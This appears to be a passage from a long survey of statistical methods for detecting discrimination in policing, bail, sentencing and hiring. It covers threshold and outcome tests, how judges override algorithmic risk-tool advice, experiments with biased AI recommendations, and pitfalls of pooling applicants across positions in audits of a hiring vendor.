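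$$\text{search rate} = P(R \ge t) \qquad \text{success rate} = E[R \mid R \ge t]$$

The search rate and the success rate are not enough to work out the threshold. In one pair of examples from the paper, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers succeed. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, which would disadvantage red drivers. They fit thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue equally well if blue drivers' risks are more spread out.

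The test gets the missing information by comparing departments. It assumes that risks in each group follow a beta distribution, a curve with one adjustable number for its average and another for its spread. Each number combines an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of the department that is the same for every race. For four racial groups and 100 departments, this reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed search and success rates. A computer then looks for the thresholds and curves that best fit those rates, while favouring values that the analysts consider plausible in advance.

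The estimated search thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. Officers therefore seemed to need about half as much suspicion to search a black driver as a white one.

In Raleigh, the threshold test reversed the result of the outcome test. Officers there searched black drivers twice as often as white drivers (4% against 2%) and found contraband in more of those searches (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the black drivers had contraband in plain view. Such searches usually succeed, so they would raise the average success rate whatever threshold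 officers applied in doubtful cases.

As a check, the researchers replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and found only small differences in the thresholds. But a lower threshold can have a legitimate cause. Officers may accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious offence, and the North Carolina records did not include the suspected offence.

The more basic weakness is that the result depends partly on the assumed curves and on what the analysts considered plausible beforehand. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias* makes this criticism, which matters most for the size of the estimated gap. A reader who doubts that race has the same effect on risk in Raleigh as in a small coastal town has little reason to trust the difference between 15% and 7%, though a gap in that direction may still exist.

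Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found another sign of this fragility. Researchers sometimes compare stops made in daylight with stops made at the same clock time after dark, when it is harder for officers to see a person's race. The mix of people on the street should be similar, so a change in whom officers stop suggests bias. But when Yuan and Ye ran the usual threshold test separately on daylight and dark stops in New York, it produced very different risk curves for the same racial group.

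Their version forces the curves to match and requires each group's threshold to be no higher in the dark. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the older test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the older test's better estimates to overfitting, which is strange because they compared the estimates with the true thresholds in the simulation. The simulated officers also followed the rule that the new test assumes, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real officers.

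### When two weak tests agree

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) avoid estimating thresholds. They require two findings before concluding that a group faces a higher bar for loans: the bank approves a smaller share of the group's applicants, and those it approves repay more often.

Suppose the bar for group B were no higher than the bar for everyone else. If B's applicants were generally safer, the bank would approve at least as large a share of them, which contradicts the first finding. If they were generally riskier, those it approved would repay no more often than other borrowers, which contradicts the second. So the bar for B must be higher, and the analyst can conclude this without knowing which group is safer.

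The argument holds only if one group is "generally safer" in a strict sense, meaning that as the chance of repayment rises, group B's share of the applicants either never falls or never rises. The imaginary drivers break this condition, because everyone with a 50% risk is black and everyone with a 75% risk is white. If 10% of the white drivers and 20% of the black drivers belong to the riskier type, officers who apply the same 10% threshold to everyone will search black drivers twice as often, and those searches will succeed less often than searches of white drivers, so both tests will indicate discrimination where there is none.

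It is still unclear how often this happens in practice. Simoiu and colleagues wrote that their example with red and blue drivers, in which both simple tests give the wrong answer, "seems quite ordinary". Goel, who worked on both papers, later checked the condition with Gaebler on data about loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. But they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records, and groups whose risks are similarly spread out in those records may not look that way to an officer at the roadside.

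Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people. When the two tests disagree, as they do for black drivers in Raleigh, the result is inconclusive.

### Comparing defendants who would behave alike

Arnold and colleagues compare the release rates of white and black defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning that either both would stay out of trouble if released, or both would miss court or be arrested again. They call the difference disparate impact. This is narrower than the gap in overall release rates because it leaves out any part of that gap that comes from differences in later behaviour.

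The calculation does not require knowing how each detained defendant would have behaved. Among defendants of race r who would stay out of trouble, the release rate is:

$$\frac{\text{share of group } r \text{ released who then stay out of trouble}}{1-\mu_r}$$

The top line comes directly from court records. The only unknown is μ_r, the share of the whole group who would get into trouble if judges released everyone.

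To estimate μ_r, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of judges, as the New York bail study described earlier did. They could have measured μ_r directly from the cases of a judge who released everyone. No judge is that lenient, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for white and black defendants, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. A straight line gave an average risk of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for black defendants. A flexible curve, which depends more on the most lenient judges, gave 34.6% and 43.6%.

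The published averages are enough for a rough version of the rest of the calculation, using the flexible curve and ignoring differences between courts and periods:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released and got into trouble | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would get into trouble if all were released (estimate) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
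| Release rate among those who would stay out of trouble | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 59% | 53% |

The gap is about 4 points for the first kind of defendant and 6 for the second. The average, weighted by how common each kind is, is about 4.7 points, out of a total gap of 7.2.

With the adjustment for court and period, Arnold and colleagues estimate the disparate impact at 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, which they round to two-thirds. Using the straight line instead gave 5.4 points, or 79%. They estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more readily than black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting for charges and criminal records lowered the estimate of disparate impact from 4.2 points to 3.5, so those facts seem to account for some of it.

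The main risk is that the trend may not hold beyond the range of actual judges. If the white average is right, the disparate impact would disappear only if the black average were 51.6%, which would make the difference in risk almost twice the largest estimate. The records alone do not rule this out, since the black average would be 53.6% if every detained black defendant would have got into trouble if released. There is less uncertainty for the most lenient judges, because at a release rate of 90% the possible range for the disparate impact is 4 to 7 points even without extending the trend. But when the researchers let each judge's leniency change over time, their estimates stayed similar and became too imprecise to exclude zero.

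If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the study overstates their risk and understates the disparate impact. The results were similar when the study counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

This measure is a weighted average of the gaps in the judges' two error rates, so the dispute over whether unequal error rates are unfair also applies to it. Infra-marginality alone can produce such gaps, so the 4.2 points do not measure prejudice.

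### Prejudice, mistaken beliefs and accurate generalisations

Economists distinguish three reasons why a judge might treat two groups differently, including prejudice and mistaken beliefs. A prejudiced judge might release white defendants up to a 60% risk of misconduct but black defendants only up to 50%. A judge with a mistaken belief might apply the 60% limit to everyone but overestimate each black defendant's risk by ten percentage points, and so detain black defendants whose real risk is above 50%. Both judges would make the same decisions, with the same outcomes, so researchers cannot tell them apart from court records. Giving both judges accurate risk figures might reveal the difference, since only the second would have a reason to change.

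The third reason is accurate statistical discrimination. Some defendants' files contain little information, and a judge may know that among these defendants the risk of misconduct is 55% for white defendants and 65% for black defendants. If the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 60%, the white defendants are released and the black defendants are detained. The estimates are correct and the threshold is the same for both groups, yet 35% of the detained black defendants would not have committed misconduct if released. American law forbids judges to use race in this way even when it helps to predict misconduct.

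An outcome test cannot detect this third kind, even in the improved version that David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed in 2018. Their version avoids the problem of infra-marginality by comparing only defendants near the threshold. But a judge who generalises accurately has the same threshold for both groups, so defendants near it are equally risky in both groups and the judge passes the test.

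To estimate how much each reason contributed in New York, Arnold and colleagues built a model in which judges see an imperfect signal of each defendant's risk. Judges could differ in how well they read the signal and in how much risk they would accept. In the model, the risk of misconduct was 65.1% for white defendants on the borderline of release and 57.6% for black defendants on the borderline. The difference suggests prejudice or mistaken beliefs, although its margin of error is nearly as large as the difference.

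The model also showed two forms of statistical discrimination, which had opposite effects. Black defendants had a higher average risk, which made judges more cautious about each of them. But the signals about them were also less precise, which helped them. When a signal is less precise, a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk stays closer to the group's average. That average was well below the level at which judges detained people, so fewer black defendants were judged to be above it.

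As a result, removing the prejudice and mistaken beliefs would not produce equal treatment. When the researchers raised black release rates in the model until borderline defendants of both races were equally risky, the average disparate impact went from 4.7 points against black defendants to 4.2 points against white defendants. When they mostly lowered white release rates instead, the average was 0.6 points against white defendants. A court would have to decide which kind of equality it wanted, as with the conflicting criteria for tools.

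*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) modelled the decisions of people who evaluated applicants for an online lender and similarly found that both preferences and beliefs contributed to gender bias. In simulations, removing either kind of bias increased the company's profits and narrowed the gender gap in how often creditworthy applicants got loans. Like the bail model, this model can separate preferences from beliefs only by making assumptions about how evaluators think.

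### Using a model's bias to measure a person's

A tool that learns from biased decisions tends to repeat their bias. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) relies on this tendency to detect bias in the original decisions. The method is for organisations that have many past decisions but know the right answer in only a few hundred other cases, for example because a panel of experts has studied them carefully.

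The method first trains a separate model to imitate each decision-maker. It then sets the model's threshold for each group so that the model selects c times as many people as the decision-maker did, with the same c for every group. This prevents the model from adding its own bias, for instance by selecting too few women. Next, the model decides the cases with known answers. Finally, the method compares how often the model selects qualified people from each group and divides the gap by c.

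For example, a recruiter picked 100 women and 200 men. The analyst adjusts the model until it would pick 80 women and 160 men from the same files, which is 0.8 times the recruiter's number for each group. On the panel's cases, the model selects 40% of the qualified women and 60% of the qualified men, a gap of 20 percentage points. The estimate of the recruiter's own gap is therefore 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points.

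Dong and colleagues tested this on four public datasets with simulated decision-makers. In one set of tests, these selected 95% of the qualified men and between 54% and 90% of the qualified women, so the true gaps ran from 5 to 41 points. The table gives the average error of the estimated gap, in percentage points, when 20% of people were qualified and the analyst had 100 known answers per group:

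| Dataset | Imitating the decision-maker | Comparing selection rates | Predicting the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.2 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Credit default | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.5 |
| Promotion | 8.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Hospital readmission | 8.1 | 15.2 | 13.7 |

The last column shows results for a more obvious approach, which trains a model on the known answers and treats its predictions as correct for all the other cases. Imitation did better than this approach on three datasets and about equally well on the credit dataset. With 400 known answers per group, imitation's errors fell to between 4.6 and 8.9 points. Errors of that size are small enough to identify a badly biased recruiter, but too large to distinguish a 5-point gap from no gap.

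The method is mathematically guaranteed to work only if the model of each person's decisions has the right form. The researchers violated this assumption by simulating decisions with one type of model and imitating them with another, and the method still worked. But the simulated decision-makers used only recorded facts, while real ones also see information that isn't recorded.

The method can miss bias when the human decision-maker has information that the model lacks. Suppose half of the men and half of the women applying for a job are qualified, but nothing in their files shows which ones. A recruiter interviews everyone and chooses half of each group. The recruiter can tell from the interviews exactly which men are qualified, but misreads the women and in effect chooses among them at random. The recruiter therefore selects all of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, a gap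 of 50 percentage points. A model that sees only the files will select half of the qualified people in each group, so the method will show no gap.

The method can also become circular, because it measures bias only against the panel's answers. If 100 men and 100 women are qualified but the panel recognises all of the men and only 60 of the women, a recruiter who picks exactly those 160 people will appear unbiased. Because people can share a prejudice, Dong and colleagues reject using the decision-makers' majority view as the right answer. They recommend using experts who have more time and better conditions for deliberation. More time may reduce careless stereotyping, but it won't correct a belief that the experts and the recruiters share. Checking the panel would require evidence from outside it, such as how well the people it rejected perform when someone hires them anyway.

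## Detecting bias when people decide with AI advice

Measuring a tool's bias and a judge's bias separately does not show how biased the judge's decisions will be with the tool's advice. Judges follow some recommendations and override others, so the bias in their decisions depends on which defendants' recommendations they override.

### Selective overrides

A hypothetical court has 100 defendants in each of two equally risky groups, A and B. Without advice, its judges release 60 people in group A and 55 in group B. The court then adopts a tool that recommends releasing 80 people in each group and detaining the other 20.

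| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released without advice | 60 | 55 |
| Tool recommends release | 80 | 80 |
| Judge detains despite a recommendation to release | 4 | 20 |
| Judge releases despite a recommendation to detain | 4 | 2 |
| Released with advice | 80 | 62 |

The tool treats the groups identically, and the judges now release more people in both. But the gap between the groups' release rates grows from 5 percentage points to 18, mainly because judges reject 25% of the recommendations to release someone in group B and only 5% of those in group A. Nobody would have predicted the wider gap from either an audit of the tool or an audit of the judges before they started using it.

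If the tool recommends release for a share a of a group, and judges reject a share h of those recommendations and a share l of the recommendations to detain, then:

$$\text{release rate} = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,l$$

For group B, this is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62. An even-handed tool makes *a* equal in the two groups, but *h* and *l* depend on the judges. Judges can also shrink a gap. If a tool is too harsh on group B and judges mostly reject its harsh advice about that group, their decisions will be more equal than its recommendations.

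An auditor therefore needs to know how often judges override the tool in each direction for each group. A single override rate can hide the problem. Suppose judges overrode ten recommendations in each group, always to release people in A and always to detain people in B. The override rates would match, but judges would release 90 people in A and 70 in B.

Override rates can differ between groups even if the judges are not biased. In group B, more of the people recommended for release may have scores close to the tool's threshold, where one extra fact from the hearing can reasonably change the decision. Comparing people with the same score reduces this problem, but the judge may still know relevant things about them that the auditor does not.

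### Hiding the group from the tool

Developers often leave race or sex out of a tool, hoping to make decisions fairer. If the tool's predictions took effect automatically, this would remove any gap between people whose data were otherwise identical. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that leaving out this information can make decisions less fair when a person with mistaken beliefs makes the final decision.

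Suppose a manager has to estimate how well applicants with the same education would do on a maths test. The manager believes that the men average 70 points and the women 50, but they actually average 62 and 58. There are equal numbers of men and women, so a tool that ignores sex reports the overall average of 60 for everyone. The manager already expected that overall average and so has no reason to change either estimate. A tool that uses sex reports 62 for men and 58 for women, and a manager who trusts it completely will adopt those figures.

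| | Gap in the tool's predictions | Gap in the manager's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ignores sex | 0 points | 20 points |
| Tool uses sex | 4 points | 4 points |

A surprising overall average would not help either. If the tool that ignores sex reported 66, the manager would raise the estimates for men and women by the same amount and keep the 20-point gap. With the tool that uses sex, the gap shrinks as the manager's trust in it grows:

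$$\text{final gap} = (1-w)\,\delta + w\,\Delta$$

Here δ is the gap the manager believes exists, Δ is the gap the tool reports, and w is the weight the manager puts on the tool. When w is one half, the final gap is 12 points.

This simple version assumes that the manager is equally sure about men and women. A manager who was less sure about women would revise the estimate for women more after a surprise, which could widen or narrow the gap. The result also assumes that the manager had exaggerated a difference between the sexes. Accurate figures would widen the gap if the manager had underestimated the difference, and they might not affect a manager who simply preferred men. Even where a tool that uses sex as an input would help, the law may forbid it.

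Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated people's maths scores from each person's age, sex and education. Participants also saw an average score for similar people. Some saw an average that combined men and women, and others saw one that covered only people of the same sex as the person they were rating.

Participants rated women lower than men overall with the combined average, but the gap was indistinguishable from zero with separate averages. Women had scored higher than men, so even equal ratings understated women's performance.

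These results are preliminary. The participants misunderstood how the relationship between education, age and maths scores differed for men and women. This mistake was subtler than the manager's, because they did not generally rate women below men with similar profiles.

### What the judge did with the advice in Dane County

The best evidence from a real court comes from the Dane County trial, in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge got the printout with the PSA's advice only if the number was even. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, the first for each arrested person.

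The counts of agreement and disagreement in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how selectively the judge used the advice:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge followed the recommendation, or would have matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge imposed cash bail | 15% of such recommendations | 11% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 57% of such recommendations | 48% |
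| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But even with the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and only about a ninth of those for a signature bond. The advice seems to have made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, which left the overall share of cash bail almost unchanged.

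### Why random assignment solves the missing-data problem

More agreement is an improvement only if the judge makes fewer mistakes. Random assignment lets researchers calculate the change in mistakes, even though nobody knows how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

The following figures for new criminal activity come from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which used a slightly older version of the data.

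| Share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime on a signature bond (false positive) | unknown | unknown |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime on a signature bond | unknown | unknown |

Let q be the share of all arrested people who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Because the case number decided who got the printout, q should be the same in both columns, apart from chance. The false positives must then be q − 52.4% without the printout and q − 53.1% with it. Subtracting one from the other removes q:

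$$(q - 53.1\%) - (q - 52.4\%) = -0.7 \text{ points}$$

The change in false negatives can be observed directly and is −1.1 points. Together, the two changes reduce the judge's mistakes by 1.7 points (added before rounding), and this calculation doesn't require guessing what any particular person would have done.

The total number of mistakes remains uncertain because q does not cancel out of it. Without the printout, the judge could have been wrong in about 23% to 48% of cases. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it divides the false positives by q. The direction of its change is known, but the size of the change can only be given as a range, here −0.9 to −1.3 points before allowing for chance. An auditor measuring how advice changed the gap between two groups' false positive rates has this problem in each group.

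The cancellation depends on the advice affecting defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants that the tool had rated them dangerous and this changed how they behaved. The judge might also have learned the formula from the printouts and applied it in cases without a printout, which would make the advice look less influential than it was. The researchers used only first cases partly to guard against one case influencing another, and their earlier checks found no sign of this.

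### What the null result can exclude

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's mistakes, either overall or among white people, non-white people, men or women. The advice may still have had an effect. A simple calculation from the counts above, without adjusting for differences between cases, gives a 95% confidence interval of −9.0 to +5.5 percentage points for the change in mistakes.

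The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the PSA prevented one mistake in every ten cases. The PSA could still have prevented one in every 20, which would matter a great deal to a court handling thousands of cases, or caused about that many. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates "relatively precise", and their adjustments for case characteristics can somewhat narrow the range of plausible effects.

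The evidence on race is just as limited. Without the printout, the judge imposed cash bail on 27.3% of non-white people and 23.4% of white people. With it, the figures were 26.3% and 25.0%. The gap shrank by 2.7 points, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 10.5 points to an increase of 5.2, so the advice could have eliminated the original 3.9-point gap or more than doubled it. A 13-point increase like the one in the imaginary court is very unlikely.

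The published analysis covers about 40% of the cases in the trial. If the rest are similar, the full data should narrow the interval for the racial gap from about 8 points on either side of the estimate to about 5. Even then, a change of 3 or 4 points could go undetected.

The gap between women and men changed more than the gap between racial groups. The share of women who got cash bail fell from 21% to 16% with the printout, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. The earlier analysis treated signs of a growing gender gap as suggestive. In a simple comparison, a change of this size could easily be due to chance, and researchers who look at several groups should expect to see one occasionally.

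The comparison between the judge and the tool gave clearer results. For non-white people, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made without the printout. By often rejecting harsh advice, the judge therefore protected some of the people about whom an audit of the recommendations would have raised concerns. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also harsher than the judge in every group when the researchers gave it the facts that the PSA uses.

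Whether the judge did better than the tool overall depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. If unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond, the data suggest that the judge did better. At lower ratios, the data do not show which did better.

### Overrides in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia's courts began using a risk tool in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people who scored just above and just below the tool's cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. These people were almost equally risky, so a sudden difference in their sentences at the cutoff should mainly reflect the recommendation.

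People who narrowly qualified for a favourable recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated as a result of their sentence, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all people with a favourable recommendation avoided incarceration.

Judges were especially reluctant to follow the tool when a defendant's youth raised the risk score. Young people reoffend more often, so they got higher scores, but courts have traditionally considered them less blameworthy. After judges began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An audit of the tool alone would therefore have greatly overstated the harm to young defendants.

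Judges used the same discretion less favourably for black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. In the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, the racial gap widened. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, but judges in these courts were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

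A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Leniency also increased more in whiter counties after the law. This can widen the statewide racial gap even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike, because a larger share of white defendants benefit from the leniency.

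Differences in overrides matter less if judges have good reasons for them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether they do in their 2023 bail study by comparing the results of judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The rest beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

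An average over all judges would hide that skilled minority. The test also scores overrides by whether they prevent misconduct. A Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old out of a belief that young people deserve a second chance would look inaccurate by this standard, even if the judge understood the risk. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise interpret the systematic departures from the tool's advice as a sign that judges had other goals. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

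### Experiments with biased and unbiased advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of advice by changing it while keeping everything else the same. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' risk, and showed some of them a tool's estimate. Participants who saw the estimate predicted less accurately than the tool alone. They also responded to it unequally. Using the tool led to higher predictions for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, a pattern that Green and Chen called "disparate interactions".

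In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Simulated AI recommendations were deliberately biased towards different racial groups, to different degrees. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants selected white, black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates, so they showed no measurable bias of their own. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time in some conditions.

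First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, a modest effect compared with that of the AI advice.

In a 2026 experiment, Daish and colleagues tested a different remedy by asking 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to fictitious candidates. They built the candidates from real criminal records, which they copied across race and sex so that no group had worse records than another. Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart that showed how biased the AI supposedly was. The advice was correct exactly half the time for every group, so it contained no useful information. The researchers generated the charts at random.

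Daish and colleagues measured each person's bias as the size of the gap in accuracy between groups, whichever group it favoured. They found that the gaps shrank with advice and shrank further with the chart, and concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made different numbers of decisions in the three conditions, which matters a great deal for this measure. The last row of the table gives the average gap for people who have no bias at all and are right 60% of the time about everyone:

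| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

One extra mistake can produce a 25-point gap for someone who judges four black and four white candidates, but only a 6-point gap for someone who judges 16 of each. Luck alone could therefore account for the whole decline. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect the results, but this is hard to reconcile with the last row.

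The charts may still work, but testing them properly would require the same number of decisions in each condition, or a measure that luck does not inflate. The charts would also need to be easier to use, since participants correctly identified which group the supposed bias harmed only 60% of the time and rated this version of the system the least usable of the three.

### Why courts and laboratories give different results

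In the Washington experiment, advice had a large effect on decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that in real courts its effects on bail and sentencing have so far been modest at most. One likely reason is that participants in an experiment often see little beyond the facts the tool uses, so its advice is a large part of the information they have. By contrast, the Dane County judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

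Judges also consider more than a prediction. A participant asked to guess whether someone will reoffend has no reason to depart from a good estimate, but a judge may think the person is too young for prison or that the crime deserves a longer sentence.

Judges also face different personal consequences from participants in online studies. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who then reoffends is worse for them personally than locking up someone who would have been harmless. Virginia used its separate tool for sex offenders only to authorise longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges from political blame for leniency. An online experiment with anonymous participants would miss this effect because they don't need such protection.

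People may also change how they use a tool over time. Virginia's judges used theirs for years and appeared to rely on it less as time went on. The parole experiment took participants about an hour, and an experiment that short cannot detect a decline in reliance, or a growing dependence on advice in a workplace where nobody has time to check it.

Researchers can also make simulated tools as biased as they like, which no court could ethically do. A mildly biased real tool should have a smaller effect, even if judges respond exactly as the participants did. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also be unusually careful about race when they decide alone. Without advice, the Washington participants chose all groups equally, while real employers in the correspondence tests did not. But the employers' gap was only about 2 percentage points, which an experiment with 528 people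 could easily miss.

Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. The Dane County results are compatible with advice that widened the racial gap in cash bail by 5 percentage points. That would be far smaller than the shifts in the Washington experiment, but it would still affect one in 20 non-white people who came before the judge.

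## How the reference population changes the result

A measure of bias compares groups within a set of people, such as the defendants who came before one judge or everyone who applied to one company. This set, including the comparison group, is the reference population. The same decisions can look biased or even-handed depending on which reference population is used.

### A hiring vendor that passes as a whole

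The hiring vendor pymetrics had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the results of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022:

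| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested separately | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

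The federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, and a tenth of the jobs fail it for black applicants. Pooling applicants across jobs treats the vendor as a single employer, and every group then passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

That tenth of positions received a quarter of black applicants' applications, about 490 per position compared with an average of about 200. This is partly because the test detects a gap more easily where many people have applied.

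In the 82 positions, pymetrics would have had to recommend another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from black candidates to match the recommendation rate of the most selected group in each position, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Spread over black candidates' applications across all positions, the shortfall is 7.4 points, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between black and white applicants. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since the most selected group was not always white, but something elsewhere in the data probably offset part of the shortfall.

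The arithmetic of pooling allows this in two ways. A group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in each position j, weighted by w, the share of the group's applications that went there:

$$s_A = \sum_j w_{Aj}\, s_{Aj}$$

Opposite gaps can cancel out when results for different jobs are combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

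Groups can also differ in how their applicants are spread across positions, and then the pooled gap can disappear or reverse even if every position favours the same group. Suppose a warehouse selects 80% of white and 60% of black applicants, and a bank selects 40% and 30%. The black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate at both. If 80% of the black applicants apply to the warehouse and 80% of the white applicants apply to the bank, with the rest of each group applying to the other employer, the pooled selection rates are 54% for black applicants and 48% for white applicants.

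Pooling can still hide adverse impact when the jobs are similar. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just above the cut-off, yet eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. This matters for New York City's bias audits, because the city lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately.

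### Many tests and missing answers

Before any correction for the number of tests, 136 positions showed adverse impact on black applicants. The researchers reduced this to 82 with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying rates were equal. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

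$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. With 772 tests, the hundredth smallest p-value would have to be at most about 0.0065, instead of the usual 0.05. The method is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the gaps counted as significant.

The 54 positions that dropped out may still be biased. Someone who was rejected for one job and had no part in searching the other 771 could reasonably rely on the uncorrected test.

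A harder problem is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercount the harm as a result, because they miss affected applicants who did not answer and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people did. This is a good argument that more people were affected than they counted, but it does not show whether the measured gaps are accurate.

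Suppose a tool recommends half of 1,000 black applicants and half of 1,000 white applicants. If 40% of the recommended black applicants state their race and 60% of the black applicants who weren't recommended do, the data will show 200 recommended and 300 not, a selection rate of 40%. If white applicants answer equally often whatever their result, their measured rate will be 50%, and the impact ratio will be 0.8 even though the tool recommends both groups at the same rate. If recommended black applicants were instead more likely to answer, the data could hide a real gap. Pymetrics asked about race after the games but before applicants knew the result, which makes it less likely that the result affected who answered, though people who felt they had played badly may have been less willing to answer. Employers could also forbid the question, so the data may leave out whole companies.

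The study does not show whom the employers hired or whether the games predicted good work, so it cannot establish whether an employer could justify using the tool.

Testing each position separately can also miss harm to a person who applies to several. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions were unrelated, only about 3% would have received none, given the average rejection rate of 42%. The excess remained after adjusting for the positions people had chosen. In the applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large companies, by contrast, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were unrelated.

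Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to only a handful of jobs, and an audit that doesn't track applicants across employers cannot detect that the same people are repeatedly rejected.

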